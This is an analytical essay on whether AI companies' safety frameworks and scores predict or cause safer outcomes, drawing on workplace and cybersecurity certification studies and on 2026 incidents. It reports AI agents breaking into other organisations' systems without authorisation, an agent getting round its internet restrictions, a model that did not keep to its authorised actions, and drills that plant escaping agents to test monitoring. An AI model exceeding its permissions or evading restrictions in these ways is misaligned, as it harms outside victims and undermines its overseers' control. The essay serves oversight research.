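An auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework, but not whether companies with better frameworks cause less harm. That takes data on harm. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes, and a fair test of this has four requirements:

- The assessors fix the score before the outcomes occur, so that news of an accident can't influence it.
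- The researchers decide in advance which events count.
- The companies have comparable exposure, meaning similar opportunities for something to go wrong, or the researchers adjust for the difference.
- Every company is equally likely to report an event if it happens.

A restaurant that serves 1,000 meals a night will probably make more people ill than one that serves 20, even if its kitchen is cleaner. If it also phones customers the next morning to ask how they feel, it will learn of more illnesses and look even worse.

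Equal reporting is especially hard to achieve. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey of cybersecurity leaders in the United States, the UK and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a data breach. Many feared damage to their company's reputation or finances. Pain and Romanosky add that reports often arrive late, so counts of recent incidents are too low. If well-run companies are more willing to admit to breaches, companies with good scores could report more incidents even if they have fewer.

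SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's July index do not compare their scores with later incidents. ISO's annual survey counts certificates and does not measure harm caused by certified organisations. The best studies of outcomes cover older standards in other fields.

### Certified workplaces and their injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard for workplace health and safety, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to have certain processes, so a certificate did not guarantee a low injury rate.

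In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data on individual workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

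Workplaces that chose certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Certification then cut the number of injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

The researchers used two methods to separate the effect of certification from differences in which workplaces seek it. Propensity score matching pairs each certified workplace with an uncertified one that looked about equally likely to seek a certificate. Difference-in-differences then compares how much each group changed. The table illustrates difference-in-differences with made-up numbers.

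| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplaces that get a certificate | 80 | 48 | −40% |
| Workplaces that don't | 100 | 75 | −25% |

After certification, the certified workplaces had 36% fewer injuries than the uncertified ones (48 against 75) and 40% fewer than they had before (80). Both figures overstate the effect of certification. Injuries fell by 25% at the uncertified workplaces, so the certified ones would probably have gone from 80 to 60 without certificates. The effect of certification is the further drop from 60 to 48, which is 20%.

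A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the full 36%, because it doesn't matter to the buyer whether the certificate made the supplier safer or the supplier was safe already. A regulator deciding whether to make certificates compulsory should consider only the 20%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the estimate comes from workplaces that chose to get certified, and a company that gets a certificate only because it has to may put less effort into it.

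The main weakness of the 20% estimate is that something else may have changed at the same time as certification. For example, a company might hire a keen new safety manager who gets it certified and would have reduced injuries anyway. Matching on past records would not reveal this. Employers also supply the injury data. The true effect is larger than 20% if certification makes staff record injuries more carefully, but smaller if managers discourage reports to protect the certificate.

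The study did not assign certificates at random, so BSI, which sells certification, overstates the result when it says the research "conclusively" proved the benefit. Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. Injuries did not clearly fall during certified years at six companies in Iran, although a 20% improvement could easily go undetected in such a small group.

Evidence on pollution is similar. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) covers more than 3,000 US facilities with large air emissions. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, cut their pollution more than the others. The result held after the researchers adjusted for past emissions and for which facilities chose to join, though a statistical correction for selection can miss unmeasured differences. ISO 14001 certification requires an outside audit, which may be why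 this standard did better than the early Responsible Care programme.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to AI security because it deals with attackers. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated attacks from the internet. It requires five kinds of control, including firewalls and prompt software updates. An organisation assesses itself for the basic certificate, and a certifier checks the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, also requires a test of the organisation's systems.

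Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had previously held a certificate and 516 that never had. The evaluators weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but did not match individual organisations. They did not compare numbers of successful attacks, partly because victims might not disclose them.

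Most of the results are therefore opinions. For example, 91% of users said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected against a common attack. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident, and the evaluators took this as a sign that those organisations were overconfident.

The evaluators also asked users how far they would have adopted each of the five controls if they had never become certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, the certificate changed little. But organisations may overestimate how careful they would have been. One large business told Pye Tait Consulting that it would not have known that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their life without the scheme.

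The figure officials quote most about Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later put the difference at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. The UK government said in a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary that it could now "prove" that Cyber Essentials improves security, and said in a later campaign that the figure was "proving it works".

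The 92% figure does not prove this, because it combines any effect of the certificate with existing differences between organisations that get one and those that don't. An organisation that makes the effort to get a certificate is probably more careful to begin with. The free policy also covers only £25,000 and is limited to organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Some holders may forget they have it or claim on a larger policy instead, while an organisation that paid for the same cover presumably expected to use it. Claims data from the years before each organisation was certified would show how much of the 92% difference already existed.

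Organisations that had little choice about getting certified would provide better evidence. Of the users Pye Tait Consulting asked, 35% said they first became certified mainly because government contracts required it. One of the UK's largest wealth management companies asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports a fall of around 80% in security incidents. Asking every partner removes much of the self-selection. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the certificates rather than other security work.

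Researchers can also test the controls directly. Pye Tait Consulting describes two studies by Such and colleagues. The first found that the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The second found 137 vulnerabilities in 20 small and medium-sized firms, of which the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. This is good evidence that the controls work when an organisation applies them properly, but it does not show how many certified organisations do so.

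### What carries over to AI

The OHSAS 18001 result is mildly encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 because it suggests that a standard can make companies safer by improving their processes, even if it sets no maximum level of harm. The benefit is most likely for common failures with familiar causes, such as a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund policy. Companies see these often enough to learn from them, as they do with falls and cuts. An AI catastrophe would be rare, and a company could keep excellent records of its small mistakes and still be unprepared for one.

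*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to study how ISO 9001, the quality management standard, affects employees. Repeating the study for AI would require many more certified organisations. NovelVista's rough count found only about 350 organisations worldwide certified to ISO/IEC 42001, in many different industries. AI also has no equivalent of the US injury records, which cover both certified and uncertified workplaces.

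Such studies are also slow. The OHSAS 18001 data ended in 2016, and the paper came out in 2024. By the time researchers knew whether an AI developer's framework had worked, the developer would probably have replaced it many times. Researchers might learn more by studying individual practices that stay in place from one version to the next, such as letting outside experts test a model before release.

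### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both SaferAI's study and the July index. In 2026, both companies disclosed serious incidents in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A comparison with the OHSAS 18001 study shows why these incidents don't imply that the scores are worthless, or even that a high score is a bad sign.

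| Requirement | OHSAS 18001 and injuries | AI scores and the 2026 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score fixed in advance | Yes, since each certificate has a date | Only for some incidents |
| Outcome defined in advance | Yes, recorded injuries and illnesses | No |
| Comparable exposure | Roughly, through matching | No |
| Equal reporting | Roughly, since all employers answer the same government survey | No, since companies have a lot of choice about what to publish |

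The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades on 3 June, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's first three incidents happened before or after that date. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, but they happened during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Any that happened before June can't be used to test the grades as a forecast made in June, although the reviewers did not know about them.

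The two companies also build some of the most capable models. A strong model that tries to break into an outside system is more likely to succeed than a weak one, whose failed attempt the developer may never notice. Companies with stronger models probably also write more detailed frameworks, because they have more dangerous capabilities to cover. Companies with high scores could therefore have more of the serious incidents, even if better frameworks make every model safer.

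Testing and disclosure can distort the count just as much. The table gives an example with two imaginary developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of agent testing in a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours per break-in, on average | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Expected break-ins | 4 | 2 |
| Share that it discloses | All | A quarter |
| Expected break-ins that the public hears about | 4 | 0.5 |

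Developer A's agents break into systems a tenth as often per hour as the other developer's, but the public hears about eight times as many incidents from A. The total also matters, because A's agents still break into twice as many systems, which is what victims care about. A company that runs twenty times as many tests should have better safeguards. But a reader who saw only the published incidents would get the comparison badly wrong.

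The index makes this problem worse because it rewards disclosure. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators covers whether companies report serious incidents and notify governments. Anthropic had the best grade in that domain, a B+, while xAI got a D. Rewarding this reporting is sensible, but it means a company can raise its score by publishing incidents that a lower-scoring company might keep quiet. The July edition also added an indicator for how companies respond to major safety incidents. If reviewers lower a company's grade because of this year's incidents, nobody can use the same incidents to test whether the grade predicts anything.

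The incidents do not support the scores either. The frameworks may have prevented others, but nobody knows how many. A better defense of the scores is that even these two companies did poorly in SaferAI's study, so serious failures at either were not very surprising. Stelling and colleagues had also warned that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", with developers mostly describing open research questions. That warning was a good one, but it applied to the whole industry, so it isn't evidence that SaferAI ranked the companies correctly.

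Investigators could learn more by comparing each incident with the framework in force at the time. If it had no rule for the activity that went wrong, they should check whether the assessors had marked the framework down for that gap. If staff broke a good rule, the failure was in compliance, which SaferAI does not claim to score. The strongest evidence against a high score would be an incident in which staff followed every relevant rule and the agents still escaped.

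### Did the frameworks change any decisions?

Testing a framework by counting accidents is slow and means waiting for harm to happen. Researchers can check sooner whether a framework changes what a company does, and two decisions OpenAI made in 2026 might be examples of such changes.

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI began rolling out Astra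 two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The classification came from the Preparedness Framework, since "Critical" is one of the framework's levels. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have restricted the model without the framework. The pause in internal work is some evidence that it would not have, because version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A company worried only about its customers would have had less reason to restrict its own researchers.

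However, agents in OpenAI's research environment had attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks before the August announcement. Almost any company would have tightened its internal controls after that, even without a framework.

OpenAI may also have expected the government to step in. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Releasing a stronger model with no limits would have risked similar restrictions. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since describing a model as too dangerous to release in full suggests to customers that it is very capable.

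#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The framework's role is less clear here. Version 2 sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. These thresholds don't cover a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. But the framework also requires safeguards against models that act against their developer's intentions. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this requirement, and OpenAI may have concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra could not meet it.

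OpenAI also had good reasons to hold the model back that were unrelated to the framework. The model may have been a bad product, since businesses don't want an agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone. OpenAI was also dealing with another incident. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. Releasing a model with a similar weakness a few weeks later would have been hard to defend to a court or a senator.

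The framework could have mattered even if nobody mentioned it in the final meeting. If staff ran the tests because of it, OpenAI would not have known about the problem in time without it. An investigator should therefore ask why staff ran the tests, as well as why the release did not go ahead.

#### Records that would settle it

Outsiders can't tell from public statements which of these explanations is right, because a company will usually prefer to say that its safety process worked. The table shows what an auditor could look for with the access that Brundage and colleagues propose.

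| Record | Evidence that the framework caused the decision | Evidence of another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release plan from before the test | It set an earlier or wider release, which the result cancelled | It already contained the same limits |
| Staff's advice to the company's leaders | It names a threshold or a missing safeguard | It is mostly about customers, lawsuits or the government |
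| Minutes of the final decision | Leaders wanted to release the model but accepted that the rule prevented it | Leaders wanted to wait anyway |
| Files on earlier models | Similar results had delayed a release before July | Similar results had never delayed anything before July |
| Computing records | Work on the model stopped when the framework required it | Work stopped earlier for technical reasons, or never stopped |

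Meeting minutes are especially important at OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute. A record of leaders considering an override and deciding against it would be strong evidence that the framework had some influence on their decision. Interviews with staff are weaker evidence because people often remember their reasons as better than they were.

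A cautious decision doesn't by itself show that a safety promise caused it. An outsider who saw only Anthropic's pause in November could easily have attributed it to the promise that the company had already dropped.

A company could make the next case much easier to judge by giving its auditor a sealed note before it tests a model. The note would state the planned release date, the test result that would change the plan and what the company would do instead. The auditor would open it after the decision. If the company had planned a full release on 1 October, but the test crossed the stated threshold on 20 September and the company restricted the model as the note said it would, the framework would deserve most of the credit for the restriction.

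## What can be learned when few deployments are comparable?

A sealed note could show that a framework changed one decision. It is harder to show that better frameworks generally make developers safer, because researchers would need many similar developers that differ mainly in their frameworks. By December 2025 only twelve developers had published a framework, and they differ in many other ways.

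Some developers build far more capable models than others, and more capable models have more opportunities to cause harm. Developers also release models differently. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, while one that publishes the weights lets anyone run it and remove the safeguards. Their frameworks also cover different risks. In METR's list, Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Google DeepMind's adds manipulation and misaligned AI, and Cohere's includes insecure code and illegal discrimination.

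The rules also change from one model to the next. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so GPT-6 Astra and its successors may fall under different rules. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar problem at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, but the final version of the framework, published that August, dropped those thresholds. Whether Grok 4 counts as a model that crossed its developer's threshold depends on which version a researcher uses.

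Some companies now have two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The new framework has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### Three thresholds for one risk

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons, so this risk should be one of the easiest to compare. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the table shows the lower of each company's two main weapons thresholds, and for Google DeepMind it shows the only critical one. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and METR's quotations from OpenAI's framework.

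| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources | "Novices" with a basic relevant background |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known chemical and biological threats |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Carry out "reference scenarios" | Create the threat |
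| Amount of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No amount in the threshold |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |

A model that could help a science graduate make a known toxin, but only enough to kill a few people, could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing the other two. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not the others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks as a research area, not a tracked category. If each company reported that one of its models had crossed its biological threshold, anyone adding up the reports would be counting three different things.

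The baseline matters because a model can look safe next to a slightly worse one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that many frameworks compare new models with existing AI, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each of five models adds one percentage point of annual risk over the last, each increase looks small, but together they add five points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by using fixed baselines. However, Google DeepMind also considers which models are already public when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a moving baseline can still affect that decision.

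### What a clean record shows

Suppose twelve developers go a year without a catastrophe. If the developers are independent and each has the same annual probability *p* of causing one, the chance of a clean year is (1 − *p*)^12. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest value that would still produce a clean year at least 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. Twelve clean developer-years therefore can't rule out a risk as high as 22%, but they don't show that the risk is that high.

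A regulator that wanted to rule out an annual risk above 1% would need 299 clean developer-years, which would take twelve developers about 25 years. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% would take them about 250 years. A clean record is also weak evidence about which of two plausible risks is correct. Twelve developers would have a clean year 89% of the time if each had a 1% annual risk and 54% of the time if each had a 5% risk, so a clean year is only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower risk.

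Less serious incidents are more common, but comparing small groups is still difficult. Suppose none of five developers with good frameworks has a serious incident in a year, while three of five developers with poor frameworks do. There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten developers have incidents, and in 20 of them (10 for each group), all three are in the same group. Even if frameworks made no difference, a split this uneven would therefore occur about 17% of the time.

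This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want the result to be below 5%. If four of the five developers with poor frameworks had incidents and none of the others did, the result would be 10 in 210, or 4.8%. In a study this small, framework quality would have to almost perfectly separate the developers that had incidents from those that didn't for the result to fall below 5%.

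A study with five developers on each side would miss most real effects. If good frameworks cut the annual chance of an incident from 60% to 20%, the study would find a significant difference at the 5% level only about 14% of the time. It would need more than 20 developers on each side to have a good chance of detecting even this very large effect. Finding no significant difference in a study of ten developers is therefore not evidence that frameworks don't work.

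### Twelve developers are fewer than twelve cases

The 22% bound assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, but they don't. Researchers move between companies and bring their methods with them. Several companies use the same outside testers. Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the work that informed it. If everyone tests for biological risk in the same way and the test misses a danger, twelve reassuring results could all be wrong for the same reason.

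A common rough correction divides the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between cases.

| Correlation between developers | Equivalent number of independent cases | Upper bound on annual risk after a clean year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Nobody knows the real correlation, but even a modest one makes a clean year much less informative.

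The developers also affect each other's decisions. Google DeepMind's framework says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the extra risk from releasing its own is probably low. Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on its rivals. If one company weakened its safeguards, another might release a model it would otherwise have held back. A researcher comparing the two would see similar behaviour and might conclude that their frameworks were equally strict, when one company had followed the other.

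### Getting more from few cases

#### One developer before and after a change

Comparing a developer's practices over time avoids many of the differences between companies. It can show whether those practices changed when the developer's framework did. The main flaw is that the models, the staff and the public mood change too.

Difference-in-differences can help separate these causes by comparing a practice the new rule covers with one it doesn't. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels, which call for proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It added them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not for cyberattacks. Suppose the company's safeguard tests for weapons rose from 10 to 18 per model after the change, while those for cyberattacks rose from 10 to 13. The new level might then explain about five of the eight additional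 weapons tests. The summer's hacking incidents probably led to more cyber testing, though, so the comparison would understate the effect.

The periods between framework revisions are also short. According to the dates on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the first three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework lasted between 207 and 263 days each, so only a few major models came out under any one version.

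#### Clauses instead of companies

SaferAI's study covers only twelve companies but contains 780 scores. Researchers could use such data to find out which kinds of promises developers keep, or which kinds readers interpret consistently. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is double the usual rate of progress, while Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating". Researchers could give 20 assessors the same data on a company's progress and ask whether it had crossed each threshold. If the assessors split 18 to 2 on one and 11 to 9 on the other, the first would be easier to enforce.

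The main flaw is that clauses from one company have the same drafters, lawyers and budget. Even if the scores for a company's 65 clauses have a correlation of only 0.1, the same correction reduces the 780 scores to the equivalent of about 105 independent ones. A regulator also learns more about compliance than about safety from clause studies, since a company can easily keep a promise that does not improve safety.

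#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If one in 100 escapes by an agent from its test environment leads to a disaster, researchers will have about 100 escapes to study for each disaster. Aviation safety programs have studied near misses since the 1970s. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules, and they usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional.

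AI has nothing as established, but companies disclose some near misses, such as the agent that got round OpenAI's internet restrictions in September. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also runs a public monitor that labels events as AI incidents or hazards, but its labels are broad. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) concerns a reported change to OpenAI's teams, which the company disputes, so the number of entries in the monitor is not a count of near misses.

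The main flaw in near-miss counts is uneven reporting, which distorts incident counts too. Near misses can also have different causes from disasters. For example, a developer that learned to stop clumsy escape attempts might still miss an agent that hides its actions.

#### Drills and stress tests

Researchers can run drills whenever they choose and give every company the same one. An outside team could secretly plant an agent that tries to leave its test environment, then record whether the company notices and how quickly. If the company caught all of 20 such agents, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 14%. Catching all of 299 would lower the bound to 1%. A company could run that many drills in a few months, whereas twelve developers would need 25 years to accumulate about 300 developer-years without an incident.

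OpenAI has tried something similar by replaying the recorded Hugging Face attack against its new monitoring, which alerted staff long before the point at which the original breach occurred, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built that monitoring after the attack and knew what to look for. The main flaw of any drill is that a real emergency may look different. Surprise scenarios written by outsiders reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

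#### Single decisions

A researcher can also trace one decision through a company's records to see whether the framework caused it, which requires no comparison group. Suppose the researcher initially puts the chance that it did at 30%, then finds minutes in which leaders wanted to release a model but accepted that a rule prevented it. If such minutes are 20 times as likely when the framework caused the decision as when it didn't, the chance rises to about 90%. By comparison, a year without incidents at twelve developers was only 1.6 times as likely under a 1% risk as under a 5% risk. One good document can therefore be stronger evidence than many uneventful years, though only about whether the framework caused a particular decision.

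OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best public candidate. OpenAI announced its first assessment within a day of reaching it, and *Path to Astra* reported the Critical classification after more tests. But only internal records could show whether the framework changed the outcome. The main flaw of this design is that one decision may not be typical, especially if the company chooses which records to release. An auditor could reduce this problem by picking decisions at random.

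#### Staggered deadlines

When a law reaches some companies before others, the companies not yet covered can serve as a comparison group to show whether the law changed what companies do. This method is poorly suited to company safety frameworks, because the largest developers fall under nearly every law at once and often act before a law takes effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's May 2026 document covers both that law and the EU Code. It would be hard to tell which law led to which change.

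The EU's rules for high-risk systems look more promising, since they cover many more companies and start eight months later for AI in products such as medical devices. Researchers could record the practices of both groups of companies before the first start date, then compare how much those practices change before the second. The main flaw is that makers of medical devices already follow strict safety rules, so they may differ from other companies in ways that affect the result. Some will also prepare early, which would make the law's effect look smaller.

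### What common reporting would add

Most of these designs would work better if companies reported the same facts in the same form. The broadest existing attempt comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report on how they apply it. Companies answer the same questions, such as how they identify risks, secure their models and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The Future of Life Institute includes this reporting among its indicators.

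The shared questions help readers find comparable passages, but most of the answers are prose written by the companies themselves. Two developers can both say that they test their models extensively even if one ran ten times as many tests as the other, so researchers would also need numbers to compare them.

| What every company would report | What researchers could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Hours of agent activity, in testing and in use | Compare incidents per hour |
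| Number of near misses, even if it is zero | Distinguish a quiet year from a silent company |
| Results on a shared test, with the number of attempts and the tools the model had | Compare how capable the models are |
| Framework version in force at each decision | Match decisions to the right rules |
| Whether each model crosses a common threshold | Put different companies' thresholds on one scale |

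*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the third row. It is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. The researchers developed it with 23 experts and included a three-page template for developers. For the last row, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) develops ideas for common risk thresholds in cybersecurity, biology and automated AI research. Companies could keep their own thresholds and also report against the common ones.

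Common reports should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and major changes and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. For example, a company that gave a tested model new tools would have to mark the old result as out of date.

Common reporting wouldn't increase the number of developers or make them more independent. A bad common test could make them less independent, because they would all miss the same problems. It would help to require one shared test and let each company choose at least one different test for the same risk.

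### Writing for the score

Once an assessor publishes an indicator, companies have a reason to improve their score on it, whether or not what it is meant to measure improves. This is often called Goodhart's law. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. The paper's suggested improvements help honest companies, but other companies can use them to decide what to write. A company could reach the peer ceiling by copying its competitors' text without changing anything its engineers do.

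Published scores can also encourage harmful behaviour. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) found that this led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, whose health then got worse. An AI developer judged on its number of incidents could similarly improve its record by testing less or looking less closely at the results.

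Trying to score well on an indicator does no harm if the only way to raise the score is to do something useful. For example, a company that introduces a good whistleblowing policy to raise its grade still has a good policy. Assessors should therefore prefer evidence that is hard to fake, such as a company catching 19 of 20 surprise escapes, which is difficult without good monitoring. A sentence about monitoring is weaker evidence because a company can add it in a minute.

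Assessors can also hold some criteria back until they have finished scoring. If a company gains 20 points on the criteria it knew about and only 2 on similar ones it didn't, it has probably been writing to raise its score. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, but companies can't fix problems they don't know about, and outsiders can't check whether secret criteria are fair. Changing the criteria every year would also make it harder to follow companies over time, which is why the Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators mostly stable.

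A sensible compromise would be to keep about 50 of SaferAI's 65 criteria fixed and replace the other 15 each year, publishing the replacements along with the scores. The fixed criteria would show trends, and the new ones would help assessors check whether those trends were real. Assessors could also pick a few commitments at random, ask the company for evidence that it had carried them out, and give no credit for any it couldn't support. The company would then gain less from making promises it didn't intend to keep.
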